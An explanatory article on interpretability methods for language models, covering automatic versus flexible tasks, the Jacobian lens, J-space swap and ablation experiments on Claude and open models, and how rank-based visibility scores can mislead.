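# Automatic and flexible readout in probing studies of language models: the accuracy gap and its effect on measured visibility

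## What do "readout", "automatic" and "flexible" mean in a probing study?

In a probing study of a language model, researchers examine the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output to find out what information those numbers carry. Often they look for something the model has to infer, such as the language of a text. A Spanish passage rarely contains the word "Spanish", but a model that couldn't tell Spanish from Turkish couldn't continue the passage.

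Suppose a prompt contains a short table that pairs Finnish with the letter W, Spanish with K, Swedish with V and Turkish with Z, followed by three sentences in Spanish. One instruction might tell the model to continue the passage, and another might tell it to give the letter that the table pairs with the passage's language. The model needs the language for both tasks, but the prompt doesn't identify it, since the table lists Spanish only as one of four languages. An internal variable, or z for short, is a quantity like this one, which the model computes from its input and the text never identifies.

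In the automatic condition, the model continues the passage, a task that uses z without naming it or passing it to another operation. In the flexible condition, the model finds the letter by applying an operation from the prompt to z. Here the operation is a table lookup, but it can be something else. For example, *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude had to either continue a Spanish passage or name a famous author who wrote in the same language.

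In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) built a benchmark around the lookup version. Each item has five prompts that share the same table and passage and differ only in the final instruction. The table below gives the five instructions, with the Spanish example in place of the Japanese passage in the paper's sample item.

| Condition | Instruction | Right answer | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
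| Automatic | Continue the passage. Write the next sentence. | The next sentence, in Spanish | 4 |
| Report | What language is the passage written in? | Spanish | 4 |
| Flexible | What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage? | K | 4 |
| Format-matched control | Does the passage contain a question mark? | No | 2 |
| Supplied-value | Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it? | V | 4 |

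In the report condition, the model has to state z directly. The format-matched control uses the same answer format as the flexible condition, but the model can answer without knowing the language. In the supplied-value condition, the model performs the same lookup as in the flexible condition, but the prompt gives it a language, so it doesn't have to infer one. Mazaheri supplies a wrong language because if the prompt named the right one, the model could copy the word, and the copy would look like an inference.

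### Where the model forms its answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers that begins as an encoding of the token and changes as it passes through a series of processing steps called layers. Qwen3.6-27B, the model on which Mazaheri ran most of the experiments, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as

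h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately. Since each part adds its output to what is already there, the stream after any layer equals the starting encoding plus everything that the layers have written so far. A researcher can therefore stop at layer 30, say, and inspect the sum.

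The model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, the query position. In Mazaheri's prompts, the word "Answer:" occupies this position in every condition. The evidence for the language is in the earlier passage tokens, and attention has to carry it to the query position. There is also a practical reason to measure at the end. These models process text from left to right, and the instruction comes after the passage, so the vectors at the passage tokens are identical in all five conditions. The task can affect only the vectors from the instruction onwards.

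After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the query position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary (248,320 in Qwen3.6-27B), so the product is a list of scores, one per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Two senses of "readout"

A readout is any step that turns an internal state into an answer or a score. The model performs a readout when its later layers and the unembedding matrix turn the state at the query position into the letter K. A researcher performs one by applying a measuring tool to the same state to get a score for "Spanish". The literature uses the word for both. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models work out the results of computer code, applies both to the same internal state. The researchers use a trained classifier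 to test whether the right answer can be recovered from the state. They then transfer that state to a run with the code removed and test whether the model's remaining layers can still decode it.

"Automatic" and "flexible" describe the model's task and how the task requires the model to use z. The researcher uses the same tool in both conditions, at the same layers and token position, because otherwise a difference in the scores could come from the tool.

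Many researchers would misread "flexible readout" here as a measuring tool that can fit complicated patterns. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026), for instance, uses "readout" for trained tools that estimate physical force from a model's internal states, and compares a linear one with a richer one that has about 4.3 million adjustable parameters.

That study extracted somewhat more information from one video model with the richer tool. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that success with a very powerful tool can reflect the tool's power rather than the state under study. In comparisons of automatic and flexible tasks, "flexible" refers to the instructions in the prompt, not the power of the tool.

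### Probes and lenses

Researchers inspect internal states mainly with trained probes and with lenses. A probe is a small classifier; *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. To build one for the language of a passage, researchers run the model on many passages whose language they know and record the vector h at one layer and position. They then fit

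P(z = k | h) = softmax(W h + b)_k

where k is one of the candidate languages, W is a matrix with one row per language and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the language model as it was. The researchers then try the probe on passages that it has not met. Mazaheri's probe chooses among twenty languages, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05.

A probe's accuracy measures availability, meaning how well the probe can recover z from the state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a model does not necessarily use the information available in its state. Barez and colleagues caution that low probe accuracy does not prove that the state lacks the information.

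A lens needs no labelled examples of the variable, because it reuses the model's own output vocabulary. The simplest version is the logit lens, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. It sends an intermediate state straight to the end of the model:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is the probability the model would give each token in the vocabulary if it skipped the layers after ℓ. This works well in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the vectors may encode information in a form that W_U is not suited to decode.

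The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, inserts a correction for the layers that the logit lens skips:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

h_final is the residual stream after the last layer. ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ is a Jacobian, a table whose entries each give the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the vector at layer ℓ changes. In Qwen3.6-27B the table is 5,120 by 5,120. E is an average over many texts and token positions, and it includes a state's effects on later positions as well as its own. The researchers compute J_ℓ once for each layer and apply it to any state from that layer. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

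*J-Space* compares the two lenses on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The prompt never contains the word "spider" and breaks off after "has", so the model must identify the animal as a spider before it can produce "eight" for the number of legs. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is one example on one model, but it illustrates why researchers who look for unstated intermediate steps prefer the Jacobian lens.

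*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order map from an intermediate state to the outputs the model can be expected to produce later. Such a map is exact only for very small changes. The lens also averages many Jacobians, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average need not behave like any one of them. By that paper's analysis, the lens favours features whose effects stay steady across tokens and contexts. The language of a passage plausibly fits that description better than, for example, the grammatical class of the current word.

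In the Spanish example, the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and the rank of "Spanish" is the visibility of z. Researchers convert this rank into several scores, which do not always agree.

### Scoring the answers

Visibility describes an internal state. Accuracy is measured separately and depends on how the researcher scores the model's output. Suppose that, at the query position of the flexible prompt, the model gives a line break a probability of 0.60, K 0.25, W 0.04, V 0.03 and Z 0.02. If the researcher accepts only the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, the line break counts as a wrong answer. Under forced choice, the researcher compares only the four candidate letters, so the model's answer is K. On one set of trials with Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri obtained an accuracy of 0.144 under the first rule and 0.955 under forced choice.

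Forced choice also fixes the chance floor, the accuracy that guessing would give. The floor is 0.25 in the flexible condition, which offers four letters, and 0.50 in the control, which asks a yes/no question. A score of 0.50 would therefore be twice the floor in the flexible condition but no better than guessing in the control. Researchers can put the two conditions on one scale by subtracting the floor from the accuracy and dividing by the distance between the floor and a perfect score. Qwen3.6-27B answers 0.940 of the items correctly in both conditions, which becomes 0.92 in the flexible condition and 0.88 in the control after this adjustment.

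The differences between the automatic and flexible conditions are much larger, and their direction varies by model. Both conditions have four candidates, so their raw accuracies are directly comparable. Qwen3.6-27B scores 0.615 in the automatic condition and 0.940 in the flexible one, while phi-4 scores 0.805 and 0.515 respectively.

In one item that Mazaheri prints in detail, the name of the language is at the top of the Jacobian lens's list at layers 42 and 45 of Qwen3.6-27B in the flexible condition, while in the automatic condition the list holds blanks. This may be because flexible use brings the language into a form that the lens can pick up. But the model also fails far more often at the automatic task, and on some of those failures it may never have brought the language to the query position. The difference in visibility could therefore reflect only how often the model succeeds at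 each task, rather than how it uses the variable.

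## Where does the distinction come from, and what did the first experiments find?

Psychologists distinguished automatic from controlled processing decades before anyone applied the terms to language models. In 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin had people memorise a few characters and then search for them in brief displays. In one condition, a character that was a target was never a distractor. After long practice, people found these targets almost as quickly among several characters as among one. In another condition, characters switched between the two roles from trial to trial, and each additional character lengthened the search even after practice. Schneider and Shiffrin called the search for fixed targets automatic and the search for changing targets controlled.

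In the first experiments, the evidence for automaticity was that people did the practised search faster and with fewer errors. In studies of language models, the same kind of performance difference is a confound, because researchers want to compare internal states across tasks, and a difference in success could produce a difference in those states.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes how a brain might organise the two kinds of processing. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them, so that a person can talk about it or apply it to a new problem. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), trace their neuronal version of the theory to the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour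 of a word such as "red" printed in green. People read the word automatically and have to override that response to name the colour.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with the Jacobian lens, which defines a vector for each token in the vocabulary, given by that token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Moving an internal state along the vector for "Spanish" generally makes the model more likely to produce that word. A state's J-space component is the part that a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can rebuild. This component never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's states. If it works like a workspace, the report and flexible conditions should depend on it, but well-practised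 tasks shouldn't.

### Swapping one language for another

To test this prediction, Gurnee and colleagues took eight short prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language (report), answering a question that depends on the language (flexible inference), continuing the passage, and detecting whether the passage switches language partway through (anomaly detection). They then ran the same tasks while replacing the model's internal representation of the passage's language with that of another language.

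For a Spanish passage and a swap with French, the procedure starts with the two lens vectors, v_Spanish and v_French, placed side by side in a matrix V. At each token of the question, the researchers compute

c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where h is the state and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives two numbers, c, which are the amounts of v_Spanish and v_French that together come closest to h. The function σ exchanges the two numbers. If c is (5, 1), for example, σ(c) is (1, 5) and the difference is (−4, 4), so the researchers subtract four units of v_Spanish from the state and add four units of v_French. Everything in h at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. The model's remaining layers then run on the altered state.

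The table shows the results for the Spanish passage.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
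| Does the passage switch languages? | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers in the report and flexible inference tasks changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the results for continuation and anomaly detection barely changed. But the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which is disrupted by the swap.

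The report result is the least surprising of these, because the researchers built the lens from a state's effects on the model's output. The flexible answers are better evidence, because "Victor Hugo" is not one of the two words the researchers swapped, so the model must have used the altered language to find the author.

The unchanged answers are harder to interpret. The researchers altered the states only at the question tokens, so the passage tokens kept their original evidence of Spanish. When the model continued the passage, attention could have carried that evidence directly to each new word. In anomaly detection, the swap may not have been able to change the answer. The test passage was Spanish with one French sentence. If the model's state at the question held both language names, it still held both after the swap, and "yes" was still the right answer.

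The model did all four tasks correctly without the swap, so it did not show the large accuracy gap that Mazaheri later measured on open models. Because almost no trials failed in any condition, failures could not have created or hidden a difference in visibility. The comparable rates in the lens are therefore a real finding about Claude on these passages, although eight passages are a small sample.

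### Counting the characters in a line

The language experiment separated a variable's visibility from its influence on the answer. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found a variable whose visibility changed with the task. A model continuing a text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters are in the current line to know where to break it, but it rarely has to state the number.

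The researchers used eleven passages of several lines each. In the automatic condition, the model continued the text and wrapped the lines. In the report condition, it gave the line width as a number, and in the flexible condition, it gave the first letter of that number's name. This time the researchers swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at every token position.

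For one passage, the lens showed no number words while the model wrapped lines, and the swap did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the width (the report condition), it answered "46". Number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65", which is in the intended range, though an exact exchange would have given 66. When the model was asked for the first letter (the flexible condition), it answered "F", which the swap changed to "S", for the sixties. Number words appeared at even more positions than in the report condition, although the model never wrote a number. In the other passages too, number words were almost absent during line wrapping, moderately frequent in the report condition and most frequent in the flexible condition.

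Again, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, so failed trials can't explain why the number words were missing during line wrapping. But the tasks had different standards for a correct answer. In the printed example, the continuation wraps at approximately the right column, and "F" would be correct for any count from 40 to 59. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model held an equally precise count in each condition.

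The lack of any effect on line breaks is also hard to interpret. The swap exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in a state. If the state contains very little of either, the swap changes very little, and the line break would stay in the same place whether or not the model could use such vectors. The language experiment doesn't have this weakness, since the word "Spanish" was present in the lens during continuation. The line-width experiment altered every position, so the model couldn't get the answer from unaltered passage tokens, as it might have in the language experiment. Neither experiment combines a strongly visible variable with a swap at every position.

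Gurnee and colleagues found similar changes in visibility with grammatical and stylistic properties. They showed the model the same passage after a question that asked it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. When the model was asked to predict the next word and correctly chose an adjective, the lens showed neither "adjective" nor "adj" at any passage token. When it was asked to name the part of speech, related words appeared at three passage tokens. Because the question came before the passage, the model could process the passage differently from the start. Mazaheri's prompts rule this out by putting the instruction last.

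### Removing lens content across fourteen tasks

The experiments so far changed one chosen variable at a time. To find out which abilities depend on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents as the model ran. At each token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and set the state's projection onto each of them to zero. They left alone the vectors for tokens that were among the ten most likely next tokens in a run without the ablation, so that they wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

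Five of the fourteen tasks hardly suffered even under heavy ablation:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects
- picking the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD)
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA)

On seven other tasks, the ablated model fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers left intact. These tasks were decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-step factual reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks were versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ablation harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

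Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract without the J-space but can't flexibly generate content that depends on an inferred context. However, the division also closely follows the answer format. In all five unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the prompt, while in the seven impaired tasks it has to produce its own answer. MMLU and TriviaQA both draw heavily on factual knowledge, but only MMLU, which is multiple-choice, was unaffected.

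Format could affect the scores in two ways. The first is that guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above zero. If the intact model scored 0.90 on a test with four options and the ablation destroyed the ability completely, guessing would still yield 0.25, or 0.28 of the intact score, whereas a task with free answers would fall almost to zero. The researchers report scores as a fraction of the intact model's, which does not remove this floor. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the unaffected tasks stayed close to the intact score. The second, which may matter more, is that the ablation spares likely next tokens. On a question with four lettered options, it probably spares all four letters. In a summary, it spares candidates for the next word but not the summary's topic.

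It is harder to tell whether the unaffected tasks were also easier, because scores given as fractions of the intact model's score don't show how often that model succeeded. Sentiment classification is plausibly easier than writing a sonnet, but MMLU contains many difficult questions. The two GSM8K versions offer the best comparison because they have the same problems and final answers. The written steps let the model keep intermediate results outside its internal states, but they may also make the problems easier, so even this comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant.

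The researchers also ran the ablation on ordinary text, where at most positions it changed the predicted next token far less than it changed answers to multi-step questions. Some predictions did get worse, however, including ones that depended on the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Continuing a text is the standard example of an automatic task, but in these passages it relied on lens content.

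### Is the definition circular?

Given such cases, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model, though they acknowledge that it would only partly match automaticity in people. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can measure it. But if "automatic" means "independent of the J-space", the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

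The objection doesn't apply to everything in the paper. The researchers had a prediction from workspace theory before they defined anything, and the result could have contradicted it. Continuation is also automatic by ordinary standards. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) supports this without mentioning the lens, on the grounds that Claude has practised continuing enormous amounts of text. This is close to Schneider and Shiffrin's criterion, but they controlled how much practice people had, whereas the language and line-width experiments did not vary the model's training.

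The circularity does matter for anomaly detection. The prompt asks the model to compare the languages of different sentences, which seems like a flexible use of language. The task is classed as automatic mainly because the swap had no effect. One could argue that it is automatic because the model can notice a change without identifying either language, but that argument would need support other than the swap result.

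A related problem arose when Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one representation can serve many operations. They used prompts that state a value and ask for something about it, such as the capital of France, and swapped the lens vector for that value with the vector for another value. The answer followed the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but never with number words. The number tasks would therefore be automatic by the operational definition, even though they have the same structure as the country tasks. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't line up with the lens vectors for number words. If the second explanation is right, the number tasks' independence from the lens reflects a limit of the tool.

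Defining the conditions by the task avoids this problem, because experiments can then test whether each condition depends on lens content. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether any given task will need the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache largely accept the distinction as Anthropic draws it. They think the swap results agree with workspace theory, because only non-routine behaviour changed, and they describe the line-width result as information passing on demand from an automatic regime to an accessible one. Their support is informed but not independent, since they developed the theory under test and discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress.

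Gurnee and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't require calling a task automatic in advance. They adapted the inclusion/exclusion paradigm, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby described in 1991. In that paradigm, people either give a response that comes readily to mind or deliberately avoid it. The adapted version used sentences that imply a concept. For example, a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implies France. The model was asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. The researchers kept only the 63 items on which the model succeeded at both tasks, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it.

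Removing the concept's lens vector from the earlier J-space layers left naming almost unchanged but made failures of avoidance about five times as common. Removing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. A large initial accuracy gap doesn't explain the difference, because the selection ensured success on both tasks. This result also complicates the claim that report depends on the J-space. Naming depended on the concept's lens vector in the later layers but not in the earlier ones, so whether report appears to depend on the J-space can change with the layers researchers alter.

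Another suggestion led to tests on sequences in which the first word determines the last. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that ablating the J-space impairs completion when other words separate the first and last words, but not when they are adjacent. Longer gaps may also make the task harder, so this comparison would need a check on accuracy.

### An attempt on open models

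All of these results come from Claude. *JLence*, an unreviewed code repository, reports an attempt to reproduce them on four open models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its developer worked from a description of the method in a post by Nikolenko rather than from Anthropic's code. The lens passed several numerical checks. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" highly at earlier layers than the logit lens did. Exchanging France for China also changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together.

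The difference between automatic and flexible tasks did not reappear. Changing Spanish to French altered the language the models named, as it had in Claude, but it also made them continue the passage in French. In Gemma-2-9B, the agreement score for the continuation fell from 100% to 24%. If automatic tasks were defined as those independent of the lens, continuing a Spanish passage would be automatic in Claude but not in Gemma. Under a definition based on the task, the result is a failed prediction on a smaller model.

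The ablation gave no clear support either. In Gemma-2-9B, removing forty directions derived from the lens reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing forty random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Automatic abilities fell by 17.4% with the lens directions removed and by 42.9% with the random ones removed. Removing the lens directions hurt reasoning more than automatic abilities, as Anthropic's account predicts. But it hurt reasoning only slightly more than removing random directions did, so the loss doesn't show that reasoning depends on lens content in particular.

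The developer of *JLence* suggests that the selective effect may exist only in much larger models. The methods also differed, since this ablation removed the same forty directions throughout, while Anthropic removed the ten most active vectors at each position. The edits may also have been less precise. In Gemma-2-9B, the change from France to China also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany. An edit with such broad effects could make the model continue a text in French even if it normally continues text without using the lens vector for the text's language.

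## How is visibility measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Visibility depends on how many tokens the Jacobian lens ranks above the language's name. Mazaheri converts this count, n, into a percentile rank and a logarithmic rank:

R_z = 1 − n / (|V| − 1)

L_z = −log₁₀(1 + n)

Here, |V| is the size of the vocabulary. R_z is 1 if the name comes first and 0 if it comes last, whatever the size of the vocabulary, so researchers can use it to compare models. L_z is 0 if the name comes first and falls by 1 each time the name's rank number grows tenfold.

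A third score, M_z, compares the name with control words that are about equally common. Mazaheri describes it as a margin in log-probability, which one could write as

M_z = log p(z) − mean of log p(c) over the control words c

where p is the probability under the lens. If "Korean" has a probability of 0.02 and each control word has 0.0001, the margin is ln(200), or about 5.3. If "Korean" is already in first place and its probability rises to 0.5, the margin grows to about 8.5, while R_z and L_z stay at their maximum. The margin also ignores all other tokens. A line break that overtakes "Korean" lowers its rank but leaves M_z unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar score to detect whether Claude recognised a test. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words.

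Mazaheri computes all three scores after the model's final rescaling step, because the raw size of a state or a Jacobian has no fixed meaning. One can construct a second network that gives the same outputs but whose state after layer ℓ is a_ℓ times as long, for any positive a_ℓ. Its averaged Jacobian is then (a_last / a_ℓ) J_ℓ, and the rescaling removes this factor. When Mazaheri doubled the states of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards in this way, the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled, but no value of R_z changed by more than 0.000004.

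### Saturation

In Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the two rank scores work out as follows.

| Tokens that score higher | Place in the list | R_z | L_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| 24 | 25 | 0.9999 | −1.40 |
| 1,155 | 1,156 | 0.9953 | −3.06 |

A researcher reading the lens's list would see a word in first place at once and would never reach one in place 1,156, yet their R_z scores differ by less than 0.005. The score saturates, meaning it hardly changes over the part of the list researchers care about most. In the flexible condition, 92% of Mazaheri's readings at layers 40 to 44 were above 0.999, a value that any word in the top 249 places exceeds.

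Mazaheri's printed item, which has a Korean passage, shows the consequences. The table gives the number of tokens ranked above "Korean" at the query position. Mazaheri's figure uses the same convention, so a rank of 0 means first place.

| Condition | Layer 39 | Layer 42 | Layer 45 | R_z at layer 45 | L_z at layer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21,462 | 6,349 | 1,155 | 0.9953 | −3.06 |
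| Automatic | 2,925 | 2,492 | 930 | 0.9963 | −2.97 |
| Report | 54 | 5 | 1 | 1.0000 | −0.30 |
| Flexible | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0 |

At layer 42, the top three entries in the flexible condition are "Korean" and the Chinese words for the Korean language and South Korea. In the control condition, which asks about a question mark, they are "sentences", "sentence" and the Chinese word for "sentence". At layer 45, nothing near the top of the control list relates to a particular language either, yet R_z is 0.9953.

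On R_z, the automatic and flexible conditions differ by only 0.0037 at layer 45. In the control condition, "Korean" gains 0.082 between layers 39 and 45, about 22 times as much, although it never gets near the top of the list. On L_z, the gap between the automatic and flexible conditions is 2.97, which is larger than the control condition's gain of 1.27. An average of R_z over many items can therefore depend mostly on movements far down the list.

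### The depth of the peak

The choice of score also affects where in the model a difference between conditions seems to arise. Mazaheri subtracted visibility in the control condition from visibility in the flexible condition at each layer. The difference was largest at layer 26 when measured by R_z, but at layer 41 when measured by L_z. The L_z difference was 3.50 at layer 41, which corresponds to a place in the list about 3,000 times higher, and 1.22 at layer 26, which corresponds to a place about 17 times higher.

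In an invented example, the flexible task raises a word from place 40,000 to place 2,400 at an early layer, and from place 3,162 to first place at a later one. R_z rises by 0.151 at the early layer and 0.013 at the later one, so the early effect seems about twelve times as large. But L_z rises by 1.22 and 3.50 respectively, so the later effect seems almost three times as large.

R_z can also move the peak towards later layers. In another experiment, Mazaheri copied a state from a run on a passage in a different language and measured how far the copy moved the lens towards that language a few layers later. The largest movement came from copying at layer 48 on R_z and at layer 39 on L_z.

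L_z is the better guide for finding when a word reaches the top of the list. However, it counts a move from second to first place as much as a move from place 2,000 to place 1,000, so a single formatting token above the word can noticeably lower its score. Mazaheri reports the copying experiments on all three scores and attributes a conclusion that holds on only one of them to the score itself. For one pair of conditions, supplied-value and control, the difference is positive on R_z and negative on M_z.

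### Levels and contrasts

A high score in one condition is hard to interpret by itself, even without saturation. The table at the start of each prompt lists "Korean" among its four languages, so the lens may pick up the word partly because it is in the prompt. Every condition has the same table, so subtracting one condition's score from another's should remove most of this effect. When Mazaheri deliberately let the prompts differ in whether they named the language, the difference in R_z between the flexible and control conditions grew about 26%, from 0.0891 to 0.1126.

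However, subtracting one condition's score from another's removes only what the two conditions share. At layer 33, R_z dips in the automatic, report, flexible and control conditions, but the dip is about three times as deep in flexible and control as in the other two. Comparing flexible with control therefore cancels the dip, but comparing flexible with automatic does not. Near that layer, the second comparison would understate how much more visible the language is in the flexible condition, because of a dip that may be unrelated to the language.

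In the report condition, the model's answer is the name of the language, so that name may rank high partly because the model is about to produce it.

The scores also depend on the model's vocabulary. "Spanish" with and without a leading space are usually separate tokens, and a researcher has to choose which to look up. Qwen3.6-27B has a single token for each of the twenty language names in Mazaheri's benchmark, but Mistral-Small-3.2-24B has one for only seven. Qwen3.6-27B also needs two tokens for a space followed by a digit, so Mazaheri could not use these scores for numeric variables.

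### Counting words near the top

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly checks whether the word appears near the top of the list at each token position. The cut-off is the top 3 in the language and line-width experiments and the top 10 in those on grammar and style. These counts avoid saturation because they ignore everything below the cut-off, but this means a word in place 11 counts the same as one in place 100,000.

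The cut-offs would give different results for the Korean item. In the report condition, "Korean" ranks sixth at layer 42, so it would count as present under a top-10 rule but absent under a top-3 rule. In the automatic and control conditions, it would count as absent at all three layers under either rule, even though its rank in the control condition improves almost twentyfold.

The measure also depends on what counts as a match. In the line-width experiment, any two-digit number or number word in the top 3 counted, even if it wasn't the correct width. The count therefore measures how often the lens shows numbers, and the evidence that the model used the right one has to come from the swap results.

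How researchers combine layers can change a count severalfold. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of unrelated words and counted how many of the words it had already read were in the lens's top 25 at each comma. They found about six when they used each word's best rank across a wide band of layers, but only one or two at a single layer. Changing the top-25 cut-off did not alter their main findings. Mazaheri instead averages R_z over layers 24 to 59, which avoids giving a word many chances to score well but can dilute an effect confined to a few layers.

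Gurnee and colleagues counted appearances of the language's name across token positions in Claude, while Mazaheri measured its rank at one position in Qwen. These differences limit comparisons between the two papers. Gurnee and colleagues found the name at similar rates in all four of their tasks, whereas in the Korean item it is prominent in only two conditions. A count that includes passage tokens can stay the same even if visibility at the query position changes.

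For comparing different lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used a score closer to L_z. They calculated the share of known intermediate concepts in the top k at any layer, plotted it against log k and took the area under the curve. For one concept whose best rank is r, and with K as the largest value of k, the area is approximately

1 − log r / log K

if r is no greater than K. This is L_z on a different scale, so it also gives equal weight to each tenfold change in rank.

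### Why not measure the J-space directly?

Anthropic's claims about a workspace concern the J-space, the part of a state that a small number of lens vectors can rebuild. A more direct measure would therefore be the weight of the language's own vector in that reconstruction. For a state h, researchers look for

h ≈ Σ c_v j_v, with c_v ≥ 0 and at most k weights above zero

where j_v is the lens vector for token v. Mazaheri calculated the weight for the language's name, S_z, at layer 39, using the whole vocabulary and allowing up to 25 vectors.

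S_z was zero in 90.9% of states. It was above zero in only 4 of 200 states in the automatic condition and 1 of 200 in the control condition, which leaves almost nothing to compare. It also varied by a factor of 9.1 depending on the choice of k. Its Spearman correlation with R_z was only 0.24, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the states in the same order. The reconstruction included a word ranked 13,332nd but left out another ranked third.

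The overlap between lens vectors probably explains part of this. The procedure adds a vector only if it improves the reconstruction. Once it has added the vector for the Chinese word for the Korean language, for example, the vector for "Korean" may improve the reconstruction very little. The vectors for the twenty language names have an average cosine similarity of 0.50, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles and 1 means they point in the same direction.

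Mazaheri therefore rejected S_z as the main measure and refers to visibility rather than membership of the J-space. This distinction matters when researchers use a rank to test Anthropic's theory, because a word can be highly visible without being part of the J-space component that the procedure finds. The flexible condition still scores higher than the control when researchers measure whether the procedure selected the word's vector, regardless of its weight.

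### Which directions does the lens favour?

All of these scores inherit the lens's own preferences. Ostrow and colleagues analyse them by asking what happens when a researcher pushes a state slightly in a direction v. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian that gives the effect on the final state τ tokens later in context c. The strength with which the lens responds to v is then a product of three factors:

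‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

a(v) = E_{c,τ} ‖K v‖

ρ_τ(v) = E_c ‖E_τ K v‖ / E_{c,τ} ‖K v‖

ρ_c(v) = ‖E_{c,τ} K v‖ / E_c ‖E_τ K v‖

E is an average over the quantities in its subscript. The magnitude, a, is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is close to 1 if the effect points in the same direction at successive tokens. The context coherence, ρ_c, is close to 1 if the effect points in the same direction in different texts.

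Suppose a push along v always moves the final state by two units, with the same effect at every later token. If the movement is in one direction in three quarters of contexts and in the opposite direction in the rest, the average movement is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1, and ρ_c is 0.5. If the contexts split evenly, the average is zero, and the lens would not detect v at all, even though pushing along v changes the final state in every context.

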